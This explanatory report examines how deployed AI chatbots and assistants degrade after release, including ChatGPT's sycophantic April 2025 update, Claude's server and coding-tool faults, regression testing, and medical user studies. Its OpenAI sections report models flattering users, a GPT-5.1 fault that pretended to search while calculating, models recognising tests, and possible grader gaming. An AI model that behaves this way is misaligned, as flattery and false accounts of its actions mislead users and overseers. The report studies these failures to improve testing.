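
OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained publicly about ChatGPT's flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates the company's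 first statement to 29 April.

The public objected to a version that the A/B testers had liked, perhaps because the loudest critics were not typical users. People could also compare their conversations online, and praise that seems sincere looks absurd once it is clear that everybody receives it. The complaints do not show that most users disliked the update, but OpenAI could recognise behaviour that its own rules discouraged even if only a minority objected.

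The rollback removed the most flattering version but did not solve the whole problem. OpenAI restored an update from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing each version only with the one before can hide a gradual decline. If five updates in a row each made a model 10% more flattering, no single update would look alarming, but the last version would be 61% more flattering than the original (1.1⁵).

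ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update affected a great many people even in a few days. It is much harder to say how many the flattery harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises or show how common such crises were. They also arose throughout the spring and summer, so an update that lasted less than a week cannot be the main explanation.

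### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give expert testers' doubts more weight, and treat faults such as deception, hallucination and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to explain even small updates publicly.

OpenAI added the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic. The score fell by 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The experiment that misled OpenAI in April had the same design but did not measure sycophancy directly.

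One reason for caution is that OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the tests used the same grader, the model may have learned to score well with that grader as well as to flatter less.

In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for conversations with people in distress. It also began replaying real conversations, with an unreleased model writing the next reply. Williams and colleagues tested this method and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. It would have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised nearly all conventional tests.

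OpenAI made replays part of its release process. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had the model answer recent conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method would not reliably find faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. The replay also stops after one reply, so it can catch praise for a bad business plan but not a user's growing dependence on the chatbot over several weeks.

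Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI now blocks releases when experts object, because a blocked release leaves little public trace. The company still faced commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

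Another, stranger fault shows that the new tests still covered only what somebody had thought to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the goblins, so they were about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in others. The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy setting, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's output as training material. Users and staff noticed the goblins, but no test had flagged them. The goblins were mostly harmless, but a habit of understating the risks of a medicine, for example, could spread in the same way and would be harder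 to notice.

### Claude's server faults in 2025

A model can also give worse answers when nobody has retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to faults in the software and servers that run the model.

| Fault | Period in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August, with a first fix on 4 September | Worse answers |
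| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code |
| An error in software that chooses the next word | From late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out |

Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the routing fault. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their next messages were then likely to go there too, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

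Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The results also varied too much by chance to reveal a small drop. Suppose a model normally gets 80% on a test of 500 questions, and 0.8% of them, or four questions, go to the wrong server. Even four extra failures would lower the score by only 0.8 points, while chance alone typically moves it by nearly two. Anthropic also was not testing its live systems continuously, so tests it ran elsewhere could miss a change in routing.

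Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month. Its privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis, because they restrict when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported. The engineers could not search for bad replies and look for what they had in common. A company can still monitor a live system without reading anybody's conversation by sending it test questions every hour.

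Anthropic promised to do roughly that by running quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also developed more sensitive tests, added a check for unexpected characters, and began work on tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It replaced a fast, approximate method of choosing words with an exact one that is slightly less efficient.

Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, but according to the postmortem published with it, the routing fix was still being rolled out on Amazon's service, which also sells access to Claude. Although the fault had been much rarer there, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, a clinic using that service could not assume the notice applied to it.

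### Later faults in coding tools

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding assistant, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a software bug that could make replies switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also started connecting more outside tools to the assistant, and the team recommended simpler set-ups based on its tests. Some of the perceived decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex. The team improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad reply to the machine that produced it.

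Claude Code had more faults in spring 2026, this time caused by changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how long the model reasons by default, because users had complained about delays. In its tests, the change had made results slightly worse and replies much faster, which Anthropic considered acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

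The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning just once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made the software delete it again at every later step, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed reviews by people and by software, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing the change.

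Anthropic had corrected both of these faults by 14 April, when Fortune published *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), a report on users' complaints. On 16 April the company introduced the third fault, an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

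The continuous tests promised in September might not have caught any of this, because the models and their servers were working properly. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model and to release risky changes gradually. More of its staff will use the exact version customers have. OpenAI had already moved all its employees to its customers' set-up during its Codex investigation.

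### When an organisation's own tests expire

Whether such a fault reaches a clinic or shop depends on how the business accesses the model. Most businesses connect their software to a model through an API rather than the supplier's chat product. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that the GPT-4o flattery was never present in the API, and Anthropic says its 2026 faults did not affect its API either. The 2025 server faults did affect Anthropic's API, so a business's software could have passed its tests in July and given worse answers in August, even if the business had not changed it.

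Medical studies show how much a chatbot's answers can change while its product name stays the same. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put 12 cases to three chatbots in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the answers closer to medical guidelines, and others moved them further away. The study ran only one trial per date, so some differences could be ordinary variation between replies.

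A model can make new mistakes even when its overall score improves. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 on the same 191 multiple-choice questions for British medical students in June 2023 and December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7%, a net gain of 11 questions. The reported *p*-value of 0.027 is what the usual exact test gives if 16 answers became right and five became wrong. A clinic that relied on those five answers would have been worse off despite the higher score.

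Organisations therefore need results for each kind of question as well as an overall score. Suppose a court tests its chatbot with 100 questions, ten of them about deadlines. If an update corrects six answers about forms but introduces four wrong deadlines, the overall score rises by two even though the chatbot has become more dangerous. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes grouping tests by risk and blocking an update that fails any important group. In an exploratory trial across several model versions, such tests revealed declines that did not show in overall scores.

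### Fixed versions and repeated tests

Suppliers usually offer fixed versions of their models, often under dated names, that they promise not to change. An organisation that uses one can decide when to move to a newer version and test it first. A fixed version would generally protect a shop from a retrained model, but not from a server fault like Anthropic's.

The organisation also has to trust that the version stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check. A model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability before choosing one. The researchers sent the letter "x", recorded the probabilities for the first piece of the reply, and tested whether their averages had shifted over time by more than chance would explain. In trials on five small models, this detected changes better than two other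 methods. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two.

They then checked 189 models from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes. The method cannot distinguish retraining from a change of hardware, or a harmful change from a beneficial one. It also works only where the supplier reveals the probabilities. On one large marketplace, 23% of the services they could reach did so. Where the method is available, a shop could use it to alert staff to rerun their own tests.

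Those reruns are called regression tests because they check whether things that used to work still do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which runs automatically whenever the model, the instructions, the search method or the documents change. Staff compare the new replies with the requirements rather than with the old wording, since two correct answers may be worded differently. A change that nobody announces will not trigger a test, so *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running the tests continuously as well.

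Small sets of test questions give weak warnings even when staff run them every night. Suppose a shop asks its model 200 questions a night and normally gets four wrong answers. If an update doubles the error rate, the shop should expect eight. Without any change, chance would produce eight or more on about one night in 20, and after a real doubling the count would reach eight on only slightly more than half of nights. Adding up a week's results makes the difference much clearer but delays the warning by several days. A fault like Anthropic's, which initially affected 0.8% of requests, would be even harder to detect, because on one night in five it would affect none of the 200 questions.

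A fixed test set also becomes less like real use as customers' questions change. An organisation can reduce this problem by replaying its own recent requests with a new version before switching, if its privacy rules allow. It can't leave this to the supplier. Williams and colleagues excluded API and business traffic from their study of ChatGPT, so their forecasts are weak evidence of how a model will handle a hospital's record summaries or a shop's refund requests. They also found that forecasts made by replaying an older public collection of chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

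Companies eventually retire fixed versions, too. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications whose models had been retired, and found that four in five moves to a replacement came after the old model had stopped working. Going back to an older version can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query, and found that reversing a successful upgrade could lose more correct judgements than the upgrade had. A clinic therefore needs to test a replacement while its current model still works, or it may have to choose one while its tool is down.

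## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Many of the failures in the nine cases began with a decision about what to test or what to do with the results, but a clinic's tool can also break through no fault of the clinic when the model it uses is retired.

| Case | Requirement | Test before release | Missed or disregarded | Who found it | Time to discovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
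| AI Consult, version 2 | Catch clinicians' mistakes without slowing them down | In-house trials | Slow replies, ignored alerts | Penda's staff | About a month | Faster code, coaching |
| Ontario's AI scribes | Record what was said, with the right drug | Two recorded consultations | Errors in all 20 vendors' notes | Evaluators, later the auditors | Known before approval, public a year later | Minimum scores promised |
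| ChatEHR | Summarise a patient's record accurately | 447 pilot summaries | One model's high error rate | Stanford's staff | Not stated (reports are monthly) | Staff advised replacing the model |
| Legal research tools | Cite real, relevant law that is still in force | Vendors' unpublished tests | Overturned and misdescribed cases | Researchers, opponents, judges | Not known | New versions, duty to verify |
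| Legal self-help chatbots | Guide people who may not spot an error | 91 questions, later 16 (Alaska); 42 (British Columbia) | An imaginary law school (Alaska) | The court's team | Before release | Answers restricted to vetted documents |
| New York's chatbot | State the city's rules correctly | In-house tests of unclear content | Advice to break the law | Journalists | Five months | Narrower scope, then closure |
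| Air Canada, DPD, Cursor | State company rules correctly, stay polite | Not known | Wrong refund rule, swearing, invented rule | Customers | Days (Air Canada admitted its error after 89) | Damages, AI switched off, AI replies labelled |
| Klarna, Commonwealth Bank | Solve problems, relieve staff | Not known | Lower quality, work left for staff | Klarna's chief executive, the bank's employees | 15 months, a few weeks | More human help, job cuts reversed |
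| ChatGPT, Claude | Get no worse after a change | Test sets, expert trials, A/B test | Flattery, server faults | Users and the companies | Three days, about a month | Rollback, new tests |

In four of the nine rows, outsiders played a large part in finding the fault. In another four (Penda, Ontario, Stanford and Alaska), the organisation had assigned staff to look for faults, and they found some. This does not prove that looking works, because organisations that look are also the ones with findings to publish. But how long a fault took to find seems to have depended more on who was looking than on how rare the fault was. For example, New York's error about housing vouchers was easy to find, but the chatbot had been public for five months before journalists reported it.

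### Faults that more testing could have caught

Some faults went undetected because nobody tested for them. None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, and New York's staff may never have asked whether a shop can refuse cash. Alaska's team did ask a question that showed its chatbot had invented a law school, but left that question off its short list of test questions.

Each of these gaps takes minutes to fill, but it is much harder to know beforehand which one matters. After a failure, the missing question always looks obvious. Tests built from an organisation's own rules depend less on hindsight, and would have covered cash, tips, Air Canada's refunds and the number of devices Cursor allows. They would not have led OpenAI to test for goblins. To find faults like that, someone has to read ordinary output without a checklist, and most of that output exists only after release.

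Other tests used sensible questions but too few cases. The rule of three can also be used in reverse, to estimate how many cases a test needs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent cases. That means 120 cases for a fault in one reply in 40, 3,000 for one in 1,000, and 600,000 for one in 200,000, which is roughly the limit of OpenAI's replays. A clinic can run 120 cases, and perhaps 3,000 if it has a reliable model grader. To find rarer faults, it has to wait for cases from live use.

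Some tests were large enough, or nearly large enough, to find serious problems. In Ontario, two recordings exposed wrong drugs in most vendors' notes. Penda's early audit was only slightly too small to reveal the major concerns that outside physicians later raised.

### Faults that somebody saw

Supply Ontario's evaluators recorded the scribes' errors. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the April update was slightly off, and Anthropic knew from its own tests that less reasoning made Claude Code's results slightly worse. More testing would probably not have changed what the three organizations decided. Even if Supply Ontario had found the same wrong drugs in 200 recordings, accuracy would still have counted for only 4% of the marks.

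These organisations needed to decide in advance which test results would stop a release. Strict rules also delay good updates, because a tester's vague unease is often mistaken. If only one objection in ten is justified, a company that blocks every update a tester dislikes will delay nine good updates for each bad one. It could instead run a specific test before release whenever a tester objects. A direct test for flattery, for example, would probably have taken an afternoon.

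### Faults that appear in use

Penda's engineers could test whether a red alert appeared on the screen, but not whether busy clinicians would act on it. Pilots with real users, such as GOV.UK Chat's, reveal some of this behaviour. But habits change over months, and a short pilot ends too early to show the change. Stanford's researchers, for example, expect clinicians to check ChatEHR's answers less as they get used to it.

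Tests run before release cannot detect later changes to the system, such as DPD's update or Anthropic's server faults. The remedy is often to run the same test questions again on the live product, in which case monitoring differs from testing only in when it takes place.

Some of the organisations with the most impressive numbers did not measure the outcome that mattered. Klarna counted chats, Commonwealth Bank counted calls, and OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings. Counting more of these would have made each company more confident without showing whether Klarna's customers had their problems solved, how much work remained for Commonwealth Bank's staff, or whether OpenAI's model deserved the praise. Outcomes take time to appear, so an organisation usually has to measure them after people have begun using the system. It can still do this before everyone uses it, as in the Kenyan trial, where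 only half of the clinical officers had AI Consult.

### The Oxford experiment

When a system does worse in use than in testing, the reason is often unclear because the questions and users have changed, and sometimes the software has too. An experiment can keep the model and the problems the same and change only who asks the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, did this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

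Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

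| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and only about 43% of all responses were right.

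On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points when participants described the problem themselves, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. More than half of the drop therefore came after a relevant condition had already appeared in the conversation.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Participants also chose among the models' suggestions little better than they would have by picking at random. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of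 those in participants' answers.

Tests without people did little to predict this. The models usually passed a set of 236 exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% where participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. These results support the argument in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that benchmarks often fail to capture how well a model works in practice.

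Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their success on a scenario was unrelated to people's success in naming conditions and only weakly related to people's choice of action. DoorDash models its simulated customers on past conversations, which may make them more realistic, but it would need to compare them similarly with real customers to know.

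### Objections and later studies

Participants in the Oxford experiment were paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms better, or be too frightened to describe them well, so the percentages may not apply to them. But the people without a model were pretending too, so the pretending does not easily explain why they did better than those with one.

Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the correct action only 56.3% of the time on average, so perfect communication would not have made them good at deciding who needs an ambulance.

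The age of the models is a bigger problem. The study tested participants between August and October 2024 and appeared about 16 months later. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using them will do better too. A model that asks good questions could prevent some of the loss. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after somebody has turned a patient's complaint into a clear description. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

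Models still seem to be weak at asking those questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models that had to question a simulated patient diagnosed 27% of 60 difficult cases correctly, compared with 48% for resident physicians. However, the Oxford results give some reason to distrust tests with simulated patients.

Researchers in China studied much the same question as the Oxford experiment on a larger scale. According to the trial's registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva, which lists clinical trials, researchers randomly assigned participants to DeepSeek or a search engine. The registration describes only the design, but the findings would be a valuable check on the Oxford result.

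People with medical training seem to get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which details matter and may recognise a good suggestion, although the tasks in the two experiments also differed.

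Professional training does not remove the risk of trusting a model's wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who did not know that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The physicians were more accurate overall with the model, but its wrong answers misled them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises research in which clinicians with a model do better on average than those without one, but warns that favourable results may be more likely to be published.

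A badly designed test can also make a system look worse than it is. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), an earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure came from 64 responses to variants of only four scenarios. They gave the original versions of the four to six other models:

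- With the original instructions, which demanded a letter from A to D and prohibited questions, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses.
- With the same cases rewritten as a patient might put them and answers in ordinary prose, the figure was 50%.
- With the rewritten cases and a forced letter, it was 21%.

All the prose answers that failed recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders placed in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours. Much of the apparent danger therefore depended on how the graders converted prose answers into letter categories. Neither study included members of the public, so neither repeats the Oxford experiment.

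mivision (2026) quotes Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, as calling for tests with diverse, real users, comparable to clinical trials of new medicines. Such tests have to protect the people who take part. In a study described in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of conversations could still need stopping. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and received its funding from Google's parent company.

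### 307,000 test calls

Hippocratic AI, a US company, sells a voice agent that phones patients about matters such as follow-up care. Its testing programme is far larger than any in the nine cases. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a preprint about the programme, reports that 6,234 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated more than 307,000 calls. The clinicians talked to the agent as patients would and flagged anything that seemed wrong. The company's nurses reviewed the flags, and physicians decided the difficult ones.

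The programme addresses the problem of too few cases. The agent's share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38%. The difference between the last two versions is too small for an audit of 100 calls to detect.

But the test callers were clinicians. A nurse who plays a patient knows that a swollen leg matters after an operation and will probably mention it, whereas participants in the Oxford experiment often left out important symptoms. The test calls could therefore show how good the agent's advice was when the caller described the problem well, but they could show much less about what happens when a caller describes it poorly.

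The count also depended on clinicians noticing errors during a conversation. In the studies of AI-written notes, reviewers missed about half the errors or more. If the clinicians on the calls missed half, the final version's error rate would be about 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

The results for severe harm are weaker than they look. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a later company account, gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same programme: 6,527 clinicians, 306,965 calls and 99.58% correct advice in the final version. It also reports that the risk of severe harm had been completely eliminated. But most of the calls tested earlier versions. The confidence interval for the final version's accuracy (99.53% to 99.63%) implies a sample of roughly 60,000 calls. Even with no severe errors in 60,000 calls, by the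 rule of three the true rate could be as high as one in 20,000. At that rate, 500 calls in ten million, which is about the number of real patient calls the company reports, would include severely harmful advice.

Even a million test calls could not have shown how the agent would work on every real telephone line, or whether it improved anyone's health, since the callers were not patients. Mukherjee and colleagues write that live calls revealed failures that had not appeared in curated data. They describe how a misheard medicine, a swapped digit in a blood pressure reading or a voice in the background can lead the agent to reason sensibly from the wrong facts.

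In live use, the share of calls that the agent passed to a person, immediately or for review within a day, fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company presents this as a reduction in unnecessary transfers, but as with a shop's containment rate, the change could also include people who needed help and did not get it. Mukherjee and colleagues report an error rate of 0.07% for these decisions. If that is a share of all calls, there was about one error for every 11 calls that the agent passed on.

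The company had a strong interest in the result. Its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), wrote in an announcement of the programme that its methods allow over 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot". An outside group could make the evidence much stronger by grading a random sample of recorded real calls, including ones nobody had flagged.

### How published cases are selected

Hippocratic AI publicizes its successes on its own website. Its *Built For Trust* claims that more than 200 million live interactions confirm the results of the company's simulated tests. A company has much more reason to publish this claim than its opposite. Failures more often become public through journalists, courts and angry customers.

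The number of published failures gives little idea of how common failures are. Suppose 1,000 organisations each run a chatbot. If 50 of the chatbots have a serious fault and journalists discover 40% of them, the public reads 20 stories. The public would read the same number if 400 had a serious fault and journalists discovered 5%.

Registers of AI incidents inherit this problem and can add errors of their own. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations*, a register entry that software wrote from news reports, classifies the case as an incident and lists physical injury among the types of harm. But the published errors came from a purchasing test with simulated patients, and officials had no reports of harm to real ones. A count of injuries based on such entries would therefore include an undocumented one.

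Careful studies have a different weakness, which is that they take a long time to publish. The Kenyan trial appeared about 11 months after it enrolled its last patients, and the Oxford experiment took even longer. By then, stronger models had replaced the ones in both studies. Newspapers can report on current chatbots but usually cannot measure their error rates, so the best evidence tends to be about older systems.

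The selection of these nine cases also favours organisations that kept and published records. Stanford's hallucination rate looks alarming partly because many hospitals have never published theirs. Penda's problems are well known because it let outsiders study them.

Cases are still worth studying because many useful conclusions do not depend on a failure rate. One wrong answer about tips disproved the New York mayor's argument that accurate sources guarantee right answers. A case can also show how a failure happens. Any company that divides requests among different servers can check for Anthropic's routing fault without knowing how common it is.

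Acting on somebody else's failure also takes little effort. A shop that reads about Air Canada can test its own chatbot on its refund rule in a few minutes, and it loses little if the answer is right. This justifies using reported failures to choose what to test, but not to claim which cause of failure is most common or how much safer careful testing makes a system. Those claims would require a record of organisations that tested badly and had no trouble, and such organisations rarely appear in the news.

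### Legal duties to monitor

The law requires monitoring mainly for medical devices and for uses that legislators consider high-risk, which leaves out most of the nine cases. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their products perform in use and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them and keep the logs for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

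The Act's categories only loosely match the risk of a wrong answer. Software that helps a judge research the law is high-risk, but the same software in a lawyer's office normally is not, and neither is a shop's support assistant. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, it also recommended that makers of AI devices plan how they will monitor performance after sale. Many language model tools, however, are not devices under US law. The law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves, and it generally does not cover AI scribes that only write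 notes. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and an industry coalition issued voluntary guidance recommending that hospitals monitor their AI tools.

Britain tightened its monitoring rules for medical devices in June 2025. These rules affect AI scribes because the National Health Service in England requires vendors to register the scribes as medical devices. California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but its law concerns catastrophic risks and would not have covered a chatbot that flattered its users.

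A duty to report incidents also depends on somebody noticing them. A doctor who finds a tumour late may never connect the delay with an old note in which a language model invented the finding "no masses found".
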